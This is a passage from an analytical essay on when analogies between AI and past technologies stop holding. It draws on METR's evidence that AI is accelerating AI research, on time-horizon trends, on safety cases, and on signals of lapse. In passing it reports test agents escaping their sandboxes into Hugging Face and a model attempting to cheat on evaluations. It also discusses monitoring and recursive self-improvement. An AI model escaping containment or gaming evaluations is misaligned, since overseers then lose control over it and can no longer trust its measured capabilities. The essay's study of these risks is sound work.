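A mature science has met most of these obligations. In Norton's example, the conservation of energy warrants our certainty that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. To show what supports the conservation of energy, he uses a popular lecture that the physicist Hermann Helmholtz gave in the winter of 1862–63. Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, and found in each case that a capacity for work that disappears in one form reappears in another. Each case rested on experiments, such as Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces. Those experiments rest on more ordinary physics, with results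 from different fields supporting one another.

Norton says that justification in a young science may be only partial, because it relies partly on hypotheses that lack proper support. Forecasting the effects of AI is a young science at best.

If Worrall and Kelly are right, the objection counts equally against the forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy, the forecast that it will take two years, and the forecast that the sun will rise. It gives no reason to prefer one of them. Norton's reply does, because only the sunrise forecast has a mature science behind it. "Organizations will rebuild no faster in 2035 than they did in 1905" is a legitimate hypothesis, but anyone who plans around it still has to find support for it, for instance by studying how fast firms rebuild when AI does much of the planning. The same is true of "AI will soon do all AI research."

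Norton also allows facts to support one another in a circle, as long as the circle is not so tight that it would support anything. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a fortune-teller who consults his crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable. It would be nearly as circular to argue that AI's effects will be slow because AI is a normal technology, and that AI is normal because its effects are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this by pointing to bottlenecks, such as regulation, that one can study without first deciding whether AI is normal.

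### Inability, friction and choice

To forecast whether a shared fact will last, we need to know what keeps it true, which can be inability, friction or choice. Inability means the system cannot do otherwise. For example, a chat assistant without tools cannot delete a file, however carelessly its user words a request. Friction means change is possible but slow and expensive, as replacing the shafts was for mill owners. Choice means a person or a rule keeps the fact in place, as when the law requires a doctor's signature or a team at Bloomberg insists on starting its agent by hand.

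A fact about what AI can't do may stop being true for every user on the day a company releases a more capable model. But some limits apply to any system, however capable. Narayanan's example is predicting the exact weather a year ahead, which chaos theory rules out. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this.

A fact that holds because of friction lasts at least until change becomes easier, and one that holds because of choice lasts at least until somebody decides differently. Better AI can affect both indirectly, since it may make the change easier or give the person who decides a reason to reconsider. Choices are the hardest of the three to predict, because a law can preserve one for a century while a programmer can reverse one overnight by changing a setting.

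Many facts have more than one support. Doctors will keep checking an AI system's prescriptions, for instance, as long as either its mistakes or the law gives them a reason to. Suppose, for illustration, that each reason has a 30% chance of disappearing by 2035. If the two are independent, the chance that both disappear is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The true chance is probably higher, because a system that stopped making mistakes would give legislators a good reason to drop the signature requirement. Other facts need several conditions at once. If a fact needs two conditions and each independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that the fact stops holding is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. Tool-like use is a fact of this kind, since a system has to pass all four tests.

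One way to test whether a fact holds only because AI cannot do something is to look at a field where AI now can. In the keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan says that AI was close to human level at translation almost a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. About as long ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be basically extinct within five years, and their employment has since grown. Narayanan concludes that people want more of a service when it becomes cheaper. Another explanation is that AI still cannot do the whole job. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who claims that AI cannot do any job from 2022 from end to end, even a translator's. If Chollet is right, translators' jobs may be less secure than their steady numbers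 suggest, because AI has not yet become able to do them.

### What keeps the three facts true

| Shared fact | Inability | Friction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-like use | Systems left alone get stuck or go wrong | Little, since a user can switch off approvals in a moment | People set the goals and decide what the system may reach |
| Human review | Systems still make errors that need catching | Contracts, insurance and professional habits assume a human check | Laws require a signature; teams limit how much AI produces |
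| Slow adoption | Agents are too unreliable for some jobs | Firms must retrain staff, connect records and redesign work | Regulation forbids some uses |

When AI is used as a tool, human supervision has been shifting from a necessity to a choice. An agent that gets stuck after ten minutes needs its user nearby, whether or not anyone requires it. Chollet also says that AI "cannot operate without supervision", but Anthropic's agents already run for much longer than their operators work, so the claim can only mean that AI does not operate well enough without supervision. People then decide whether to watch it based on how much error they will accept. The limits on agents have shifted in the same way. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one might have thought that agents stayed within their tasks partly because they couldn't get out, but the agents in that test could.

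Human review is an unusual case because what matters most is what the reviewer can't do. The analogy with office software holds only if a person can catch errors as fast as the system makes them, and a faster system can end that without anyone deciding to review less. A firm can preserve review by limiting output, as the Bloomberg team did, but it gives up more potential output each time the system improves. A limit that wastes a tenth of what an agent could produce this year might waste most of it in three years, and the manager who set it will have to justify it again each year.

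AI adoption is slow mostly because of friction, so a better model does not directly speed it up. More reliable agents could reduce that friction, as could agents that did much of the redesign of work needed to use AI.

### "Unless and until"

Narayanan holds that his framework is the right way to think about AI's effects "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects look very different from past ones.

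With this condition alone, no evidence could count against the framework. If a discontinuity is whatever makes AI's effects abnormal, then AI will by definition stay normal until one occurs. The forecast is testable because of a second claim, that no milestone a company might reach in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

One of his reasons is that "recursive self-improvement" could describe a model that proposes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that help, which researchers have been able to do for years. It could also describe a system that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. People who announce the milestone may mean the first and let their audience assume they mean the second. He also expects early versions to improve things that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, and to leave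 abilities like creativity, which nobody knows how to test well, far behind.

Narayanan's main reason is that the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. The hard part of developing a medical treatment is often a clinical trial that takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and more computing does not remove the need for it. He thinks the friction that slows adoption in other fields does not depend on capability either, so today's models could already transform the economy over a couple of decades, and the next release will make little difference to that.

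He treats human control differently. He thinks a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems behaved well, and he calls for policy and politics to prevent it. So his cautious optimism about control is partly a forecast and partly a commitment to help keep people in control. That makes sense for someone who advises policymakers, but predicting whether people will stay in control requires evidence about what other people will decide.

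### The critics and Narayanan's answers

The writer Scott Alexander titled his reply to the original essay "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". Critics most often object that AI can help to build better AI. Thompson illustrates their case by noting that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Dynamos did not design better dynamos either, so in Bartha's terms this is a candidate for a relevant difference between electricity and AI. The dispute is over whether it affects the length of the delay.

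Narayanan can reply that better models don't remove the need for clinical trials, which take time. This is a strong argument about medicine, but it is weaker when applied to harm. Such delays slow the effects that depend on an organization adopting AI, and the critics' worst fears mostly concern effects that don't. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not have to wait for the company to retrain its staff or redesign its work. So the comparison with electricity could remain a good guide to productivity but be of very little use for judging danger.

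Critics also object that an argument from past continuity would rule out every unprecedented change, including those that have happened. But Narayanan also explains what makes adoption slow, which is the kind of support Norton's theory requires. If he relied only on the record of past technologies, he would be reasoning like Russell's chicken, which expects to be fed because it always has been. Critics therefore need to show that one of the causes he identifies will stop slowing adoption.

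In a note about Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads, Narayanan disputes the claim that AI research is such a case. He argues that automating tasks does not automate a whole process, and that even an automated process need not bring faster progress. He cites software engineering, where many people expected a year earlier that output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but he says they ship only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects the same in research as the share that AI leads approaches 100%, with people handing over whatever they can specify as a task and keeping the essential work in between, which is hard to specify.

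That last step is a claim about what AI cannot do, and it could stop being true if AI learns to do the work in between. Narayanan discounts the limits his own team found in AI researchers' creativity and judgment because he thinks companies may overcome them soon, and it is unclear why AI's inability to do the work in between should last longer. He does say that "full" self-improvement, a closed loop without enough points at which people can oversee it, could undermine his framework by breaking the balance that keeps people in control, and he wants regulators to focus on it. Naming this case makes the "unless and until" condition much easier to test, because outsiders could in principle check for such a loop before its effects appear.

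Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect roughly that loop. Their scenario, AI 2027, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compare it with their own view and think a middle ground is hard to find. Part of the difficulty is that each view is coherent. Norton expects such contests in young sciences and considers them unstable, since evidence for one theory weakens its rivals. The most relevant evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic.

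### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR's central estimate, published on 5 November 2026, is that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express reports that, on Anthropic's version of a standard index of benchmark scores, improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

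METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, does not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The estimate is fragile. Lorica notes that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. The benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, and Narayanan would expect AI to do best on such tasks. Infobae adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, mentions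 sceptics who complain of a lack of rigour or think that spending on compute is driving the gains.

A burst of progress can also come from a new method, and another such method may or may not follow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models.

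Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards this as very weak evidence, but the gap between 12 and 2 helps to show how a bottleneck works. Suppose a share f of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest goes no faster. The whole then goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

times as fast, which equals 2 when f is about 0.55. If AI did that 55% instantly, the whole would still go only 2.2 times as fast, because people would be doing the other 45% at the old speed. On this simple picture, Narayanan is betting that the remaining share will stay large, and Kokotajlo that it will shrink towards nothing.

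Whether the loop can run away also depends on its strength. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large. The total gain is then 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1 and grows without limit otherwise. In September, before METR's report, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his factor applies directly to r, then r was between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop added only 11% to 25% to each improvement. Naam thinks he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

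In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings have made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks a twofold speed-up without a shortage of compute for experiments refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that such a shortage could still appear later. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

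Other readers drew stronger conclusions from the finding. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks the finding puts progress several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 a little below one half, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He warns that small differences in the assumed acceleration shift such dates a lot.

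### Which facts a faster pace would threaten

Even if METR is right, a doubled pace affects the three shared facts unequally. It shortens the life of any fact that depends on what AI cannot yet do. Suppose that at the old pace agents needed six more years of progress before people could safely leave them alone with a certain job. At twice the pace that takes three years, at METR's low figure of 1.3 it takes about four and a half, and at its high figure of 3 it takes two. That range is wide enough to matter to anyone signing a five-year contract. And if success at the job is hard to check, the benchmarks may be a poor guide to it, and the wait may still be six years.

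Faster AI progress would probably weaken human review sooner than tool-like use, because reviewers would fall further behind. It would affect the slow pace of adoption less, since a hospital needs about as long to retrain its nurses whether Anthropic releases one new model that year or three. That would change only if AI did much of the work of reorganizing the hospital. METR's assessment measured progress on well-specified tasks, and reorganizing a hospital isn't one.

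Full automation of AI research would also threaten people's role in setting the goals. So far people have kept that role even where agents do most of the work. Inside AI companies, it will soon depend only on people choosing to keep it, if it doesn't already. Mowshowitz points out that the companies could stop automating, or that others could stop them. Hyperdimensional warns that fear of self-improvement will lead to bad policy, but supports laws that would keep people in practical control of how companies develop AI. If a government enforced such a law, that would be better evidence that people in its country will still set the goals in 2030 than any number of years in which they happened to do so.

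## How to put a date on an analogy's warrant

If an analogy depends on a law that keeps people in control of AI development, anyone can look up when the law took effect and whether it still applies. Most analogies depend on facts that no public register tracks, but the people who rely on them can keep their own dated record. They can write down when someone last checked whether AI shares the relevant feature with the past technology, which systems the check covered, and what date or development requires another check.

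### A record with seven entries

The table below gives a full record for the analogy that errors in AI-written code will do limited harm, as errors in earlier software did, because people review the code. The record is one that a manager at the company where He, Agarwal and colleagues studied code review might write at the end of April 2026, when their data end.

| Entry | What she writes |
|---|---|
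| Conclusion | Errors in AI-written code will do about as little harm this year as errors in earlier software did |
| Shared fact | Accountable people catch most coding errors before release, as fast as developers and their agents make them |
| Scope | All pull requests at this company, with the coding tools its developers use in April 2026 |
| What keeps it true | Colleagues choose to review changes, and have enough time to do it |
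| Evidence and its date | April 2026: people reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89% in January 2024; merge and revert rates had changed little |
| Lapse condition | People review fewer than 60% in any month, or reverts per developer reach twice their level of early 2024 |
| Next review | End of August 2026, or as soon as the company changes its review rules or its coding agent |

The scope leaves out many cases, such as an agent running a script on the company's servers without opening a pull request. In those cases, this record is no reason to expect that anyone will catch the agent's mistakes. The date beside the evidence is when the data were current, because a paper published in autumn may describe work from the previous spring.

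The manager has to set the lapse condition before she sees the next figures. Otherwise, when the share falls to 59%, she can probably find a reason to accept it. If she had set a limit of 80% in January 2024, the share would have fallen below it some time before April 2026. Her new limit of 60% is a judgement, and a stricter manager might say that the fact had already lapsed, since about a third of the changes went unreviewed. But they would then be disagreeing about a number, which is easier to settle than whether AI is "like other software".

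She sets the review date by how fast the share is falling. It fell 21 points in 27 months, about 0.8 points a month, and at that rate the remaining eight points would last ten months. But in June 2025 the company set its target of doubling output, and most of the fall may have come after that. She plans for the case in which all of it did, with the share falling 2.1 points a month and the remaining eight points lasting less than four months.

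### Dating a fact from a measured trend

Some shared facts depend on what AI cannot yet do, and researchers measure a few of these abilities regularly. If an ability stands at V today and doubles every D days, then after t days it stands at V × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to some limit L and solving for t gives the time left:

t = D × log₂(L / V).

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the present value from the limit, and each one takes D days.

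METR's time horizons are the best-known series of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human times. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

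In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. It put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. Suppose a software team thinks its reviewers can properly check a change that would take one person up to a working week to write, but nothing bigger. Its limit is then 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, which is 7.5 times 320. Since log₂ 7.5 is about 2.91, the limit is just under three doublings away.

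How long three doublings take depends on which years one uses to estimate the pace. METR gives three doubling times.

| Models since | Doubling time (days) | Days to 40 hours | Date reached | Predicted horizon on 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 | 258 | August 2026 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 380 | December 2026 | 13 hours |
| 2019 | 196.5 | 571 | June 2027 | 9.5 hours |

An error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the limit. If the limit should have been 80 hours instead of 40, the date comes one doubling time later, however far away the limit is. If the doubling time is half as long as the team thought, the whole wait halves. So it is more useful to ask whether the pace of 2024 and 2025 will continue than to argue over whether the limit should be 40 hours or 50.

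### How the forecast turned out

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. METR estimated the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. All three predictions for that day fall inside the interval, so we can't tell from this result which doubling time was right. The 16-hour estimate favours the fastest, and a little more so because METR tested the model some time before publishing the result.

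METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks were long enough. A team with a limit of 40 hours had therefore chosen one that METR's tasks could not reliably measure. It would have done better to schedule a review for when the horizon reached 16 hours, which the formula puts between April and October 2026, and to look for a new measure then.

On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

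OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, 283 days after Opus 4.5 came out. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours, horizons had doubled about every 97 days. On that assumption, the fastest forecast was about a month early, the middle one three months late, and the one based on the full record since 2019 most of a year late. This check is rough because the 40 hours comes from a second-hand, rounded figure ("about a working week"), and some of the new tasks are longer and more open-ended than the old ones.

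Even a recent trend can give a date that is much too late. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task that a model can complete without first writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the researchers had estimated that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

### Why the limit dates a review and does not prove a lapse

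Once models reach a 40-hour horizon, the team should check whether its reviewers can still cope. The horizon alone can't show that they can't, because it measures how hard a task a model can do. METR says explicitly that it is not how long an agent can work alone, and the team may be giving its agents much smaller jobs than they could handle.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the people METR timed started with no knowledge of the project. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Code reviewers also judge work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every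 Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions.

The gap between benchmark estimates and performance on real work may be very wide. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their own researchers gave to AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured, since an expert who knows the project may finish a task in a tenth of the time METR's contractors would need. But a team that cares about its own programmers' work should use a figure closer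 to Naam's.

In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons are 40 to 100 times lower for tasks where the model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years at 130.8 days per doubling, so a team that processes insurance claims on screen should not copy the software team's date.

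The fact can also lapse before the date, so the record needs a lapse condition as well. At the company He and colleagues studied, a manager's target raised output, and the share of changes that people reviewed fell while models were far below 40 hours.

### Safety cases

Some engineers already attach conditions and time limits to claims about what a system cannot do. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and six industries in the UK rely on them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one would look like for advanced AI.

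The simplest kind of argument they describe is that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, which they compare with trusting an infant not to steal a diamond. Testers list the ways in which the AI could cause a catastrophe and design safe "proxy tasks" that any system would have to manage first. Developers then show that their system fails these tasks even after they train it specifically to do them. They must also argue that it will keep failing throughout the "deployment window", the period for which they ask permission to run it. Regulators would have to assess the system again before extending the window. In the meantime, auditors would watch for new evidence and revoke the certificate if it undermined the case.

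Clymer and colleagues rated these arguments weak for very capable systems, since AI that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. They also wrote in March 2024 that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems could not escape to an unmonitored server. That was reasonable given the evidence then, but after July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents got out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face, nobody could safely repeat the claim without new tests.

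Developers can make an inability argument safer by showing that the system manages only much easier versions of the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues call this gap a margin of safety. If developers can express the gap as a ratio, the trend formula converts it into a time. A margin of eight is three doublings, which would take 266 days at the fastest of METR's three rates and 590 at the slowest. That time applies mainly to the developer's future models, because a model already in use changes less. But better software around a model can give it new abilities, which is one reason Clymer and colleagues want monitoring to continue.

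*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose templates for cases that developers revise continuously. Each version covers a stated configuration, and its claims depend on live measurements. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that a firm often builds on another company's model, which may change without notice, so the firm's evidence can become outdated even if the firm changes nothing. Engineers of automated vehicles use something similar to the lapse condition. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes safety performance indicators, which these engineers monitor on the road to check whether the claims in a safety argument remain valid.

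AI companies also set thresholds for themselves in advance. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports that Anthropic has set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's estimate for October, a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, includes values above and below it. A company that waits until it is certain it has crossed such a threshold may act very late, so it makes sense to start the review once the threshold falls within the estimate's range of error.

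### Temporal validity

Social scientists have a similar problem, which Munger (2019) calls "temporal validity" in *Knowledge Decays*. External validity is whether a study's result holds outside the study, and temporal validity is the kind that concerns the future. Munger points out that every use of a study's findings depends on temporal validity, since researchers learn from the past and people apply what they learn later.

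Munger's examples are shared facts that stopped being true. Western political scientists spent years learning to interpret the Soviet Union's secretive communications, and after 1989 most of that skill was useless. Governments could once secure favourable media coverage through censorship, until enough people had camera phones and internet access. No older study could have accounted for smartphones, because nobody owned one yet. Munger thinks knowledge decays at different rates in different subjects, and very fast for online behaviour. He also thinks social science has succeeded so far because researchers learned new things faster than old knowledge decayed.

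He recommends more plain description, since updating a count takes much less work than repeating an experiment. The manager could not rerun a full study of how AI affects her company every four months, but for her record she can count how many changes people reviewed.

In a later paper, Munger made the difficulty sound almost hopeless by arguing that we must know a setting to carry a finding to it, and that a prediction's setting is in the future, which nobody knows. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, reply that we still expect a light switch to work tomorrow because we understand the mechanism and know it does not change under normal use. They add that much social change comes from people learning and adapting, which researchers can study. Their view on this point is close to Norton's, and their advice applies to the entry for what keeps the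 fact true.

They also discuss Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. When American authorities published surgeons' death rates, hospitals seem to have favoured healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. The manager's measure could fail in a similar way. If reviewers learn that she watches the share of changes they review, they can raise it by approving everything unread. Her second condition, on reverts, gives some protection against this, but a count that doesn't affect anyone's bonus would be better.

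### Are the dates too precise?

The date "August 2026" is much less certain than it sounds. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With the middle doubling time, the 40-hour date falls in April 2027 at the low end of that interval and in July 2026 at the high end. METR had measured how long people take for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. When it changed its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were mostly the same. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out a cut of 60%. A 30% cut would delay the date by about half a doubling time. By June, METR (2026) could not give a firm reading for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

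All this is a good reason not to bet on a particular month, but a review date only has to be early enough. If the plausible dates run from July 2026 to June 2027, the team should review in July 2026. If the reviewers are coping, the team has lost an afternoon and sets a new date. If it waits for the middle estimate, in December, it might release five months of changes that nobody checked properly. A bank that must bring in outside auditors would pay far more for an early check, and may reasonably pick a later date. Without any date, people tend to say that things will change "eventually", and nobody knows when to look.

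The objection is stronger when the date is based on a trend that has little to do with the fact the analogy depends on. A hospital does not stop needing to retrain its nurses when AI's time horizon reaches 40 hours. For such facts, it is more honest to recheck at a fixed interval, such as once a year, than to calculate a date.

### Analogies with no fact to date

Many comparisons don't identify a shared fact. A speaker who says that AI is the new electricity may only mean that it is important. In that case there is no warrant to put a date on, and leaving the second row of the record empty is a useful result. A planner who finds the row empty should stop using the comparison as a forecast, or ask which fact the speaker had in mind. A researcher who only wants an idea of what to study next, a use Bartha allows, can leave the row empty.

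Other analogies state a fact so broad that it is unlikely to stop being true. "AI is a general-purpose technology" was true in 2023 and will probably be true in 2040. It needs no review date, but it can't support a forecast until someone adds a narrower claim, such as that people need as long to redesign work around AI as they did around electric motors. That claim could stop being true, so it needs a review date.

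## Which observable changes show that a shared fact has lapsed

A review date helps only if the planner knows what evidence to check. No one can date the end of the centaurs' advantage in chess, partly because there was very little evidence to check after the main series of freestyle tournaments ended in 2008.

A signal is an observable change that is more likely if a shared fact has lapsed than if it still holds.

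### What makes a good signal

A good signal measures the shared fact directly. If an analogy depends on reviewers catching errors, an auditor can plant ten errors in a batch of code and count how many the reviewers find. The number of changes they approve is easier to collect, but a reviewer can approve a change without reading it.

The signal also has to arrive in time. A run of customer complaints is strong evidence that reviewers are missing errors, but it comes after the company has released work containing those errors.

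A useful sign that a shared fact has lapsed should seldom appear while the fact still holds, or people will learn to ignore it. It should be hard to game, and with AI, both the staff and the system being tested may game it. Whoever holds the data must also be willing to publish it, or at least show it to the people who rely on the analogy.

Few signals do well on all five counts, mainly because the early ones tend to measure something other than the shared fact.

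### Leading, direct and late signals

Capability tests usually give the earliest warning, because a model can pass a test months before anyone changes how they work. But the results depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The author had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the companies' own.

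Usage logs are more direct, since they record what people and agents did. AI companies and employers hold most of them, though some outside firms have them too. For example, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records with productivity data from GitHub, where many programmers store their code.

Incidents and economic effects are the last signs to appear. The attack on Hugging Face showed clearly that agents sometimes go far beyond their tasks, but only after the harm had happened. A firm's earnings rise even later, after it has finished the reorganization that was expected to take decades.

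The table gives two signals for each of the three shared facts, all of them direct or late. It omits longer time horizons because they are only a reason to check these signals sooner.

| Shared fact | What to measure | Who holds the data | Change that would count | Innocent change that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-like use | Agents' running time per hour that their operators work | Employers and AI companies | The ratio passes 1 at ordinary firms, so agents can no longer each have an attendant | Agents spend longer waiting for slow programs to finish |
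| Tool-like use | Actions per million that a monitor blocks for going beyond the task | Whoever runs the monitor | The rate doubles and stays there | Someone makes the monitor stricter |
| Human review | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch before release | Employers and their auditors | Reviewers catch clearly fewer than they did before AI raised output | The auditor plants harder errors |
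| Human review | Share of changes that no person reviewed | Employers; GitHub for public projects | The share passes a limit the manager set in advance | Colleagues review changes in conversation and leave no record |
| Slow adoption | Months from buying an AI system to reorganizing the work around it | Firms and their consultants | The typical time falls from years to months | Only the quickest firms answer |
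| Slow adoption | Share of firms reporting an effect on earnings | Survey companies such as McKinsey | The share climbs quickly over several surveys with the same question | Firms credit AI for profits that a strong economy brought them |

Having more than one signal helps because an innocent change may affect one and not another. A stricter monitor, for example, will block more actions but won't make agents run longer. The third column is more of a problem, because survey companies publish their results, while an employer who learns that its reviewers miss most planted errors has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

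### Combining signals

Suppose a bank thinks there is a 30% chance that its reviewers have stopped catching most errors in AI-written code. An auditor plants some errors, and the reviewers miss most of them. The bank judges this result four times as likely if the reviewers have stopped catching most errors as if they still catch most of them.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The bank starts with odds of 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 that the fact has lapsed. Multiplying by four for the auditor's result gives 1.71, a probability of 1.71/2.71 ≈ 63%. If customers then begin to report many more bugs, and this is also four times as likely after a lapse and independent of the auditor's result, the odds rise to 6.86 and the probability to 87%.

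The factor of four is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. If each signal were only twice as likely after a lapse, the two together would raise the bank's estimate of the probability of a lapse to 63%.

A missing signal can also be useful evidence, but only if a lapse would probably have produced it. Suppose reviewers would fail the auditor's test 80% of the time after a lapse and 20% of the time otherwise. If they pass, the bank's 30% estimate of a lapse falls to about 10%. A major security breach might have a 4% chance of happening in a year after a lapse and a 1% chance otherwise. Although a breach is also four times as likely after a lapse, a year without one lowers the 30% by less than one percentage point. People who are reassured by the absence of disasters are often relying on weak evidence of this kind.

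The multiplication is valid only when the signals are independent, and two signals from one company's logs usually aren't. For example, Anthropic used Claude Code logs from overlapping periods for both its study of agent autonomy and its study of expertise. If both studies had found that people supervise less, multiplying by four twice would not be justified, because a new default setting or a rush of new customers could have moved both results without any individual becoming less careful.

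Suppose the second signal follows the first 95% of the time if the fact has lapsed and 76% of the time if it has not. The second signal is then only 1.25 times as likely after a lapse, so it raises the probability of a lapse from 63% to 68%, instead of to 87%. Jellyfish's records would add more because a different company collects them, though they also come from Claude Code users. An auditor's test at a firm that uses another product would add still more.

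### How signals mislead

A survey figure can jump because the question changed. A planner who had decided to reconsider the comparison with electricity once 15% of firms used AI would have had to do so in November 2025, only because the Census Bureau broadened its question. Asking both versions for a while would show how much of the jump comes from the wording.

A typical value can also stay the same while the extremes change, as happened with the length of Claude Code's turns. Anthropic would expect this of a fast-growing product, since new users give Claude less freedom, which offsets the growing trust of experienced users. If 1,000 experienced users let Claude act without approval in 40% of sessions, and 1,000 beginners who do so in 20% join them, the average falls to 30% although nobody has become more cautious. Following the same users over time avoids this problem. The extremes probably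 matter most for judging whether AI is still used like a tool, because an agent that works alone for an hour can do more damage than thousands that stop after 45 seconds.

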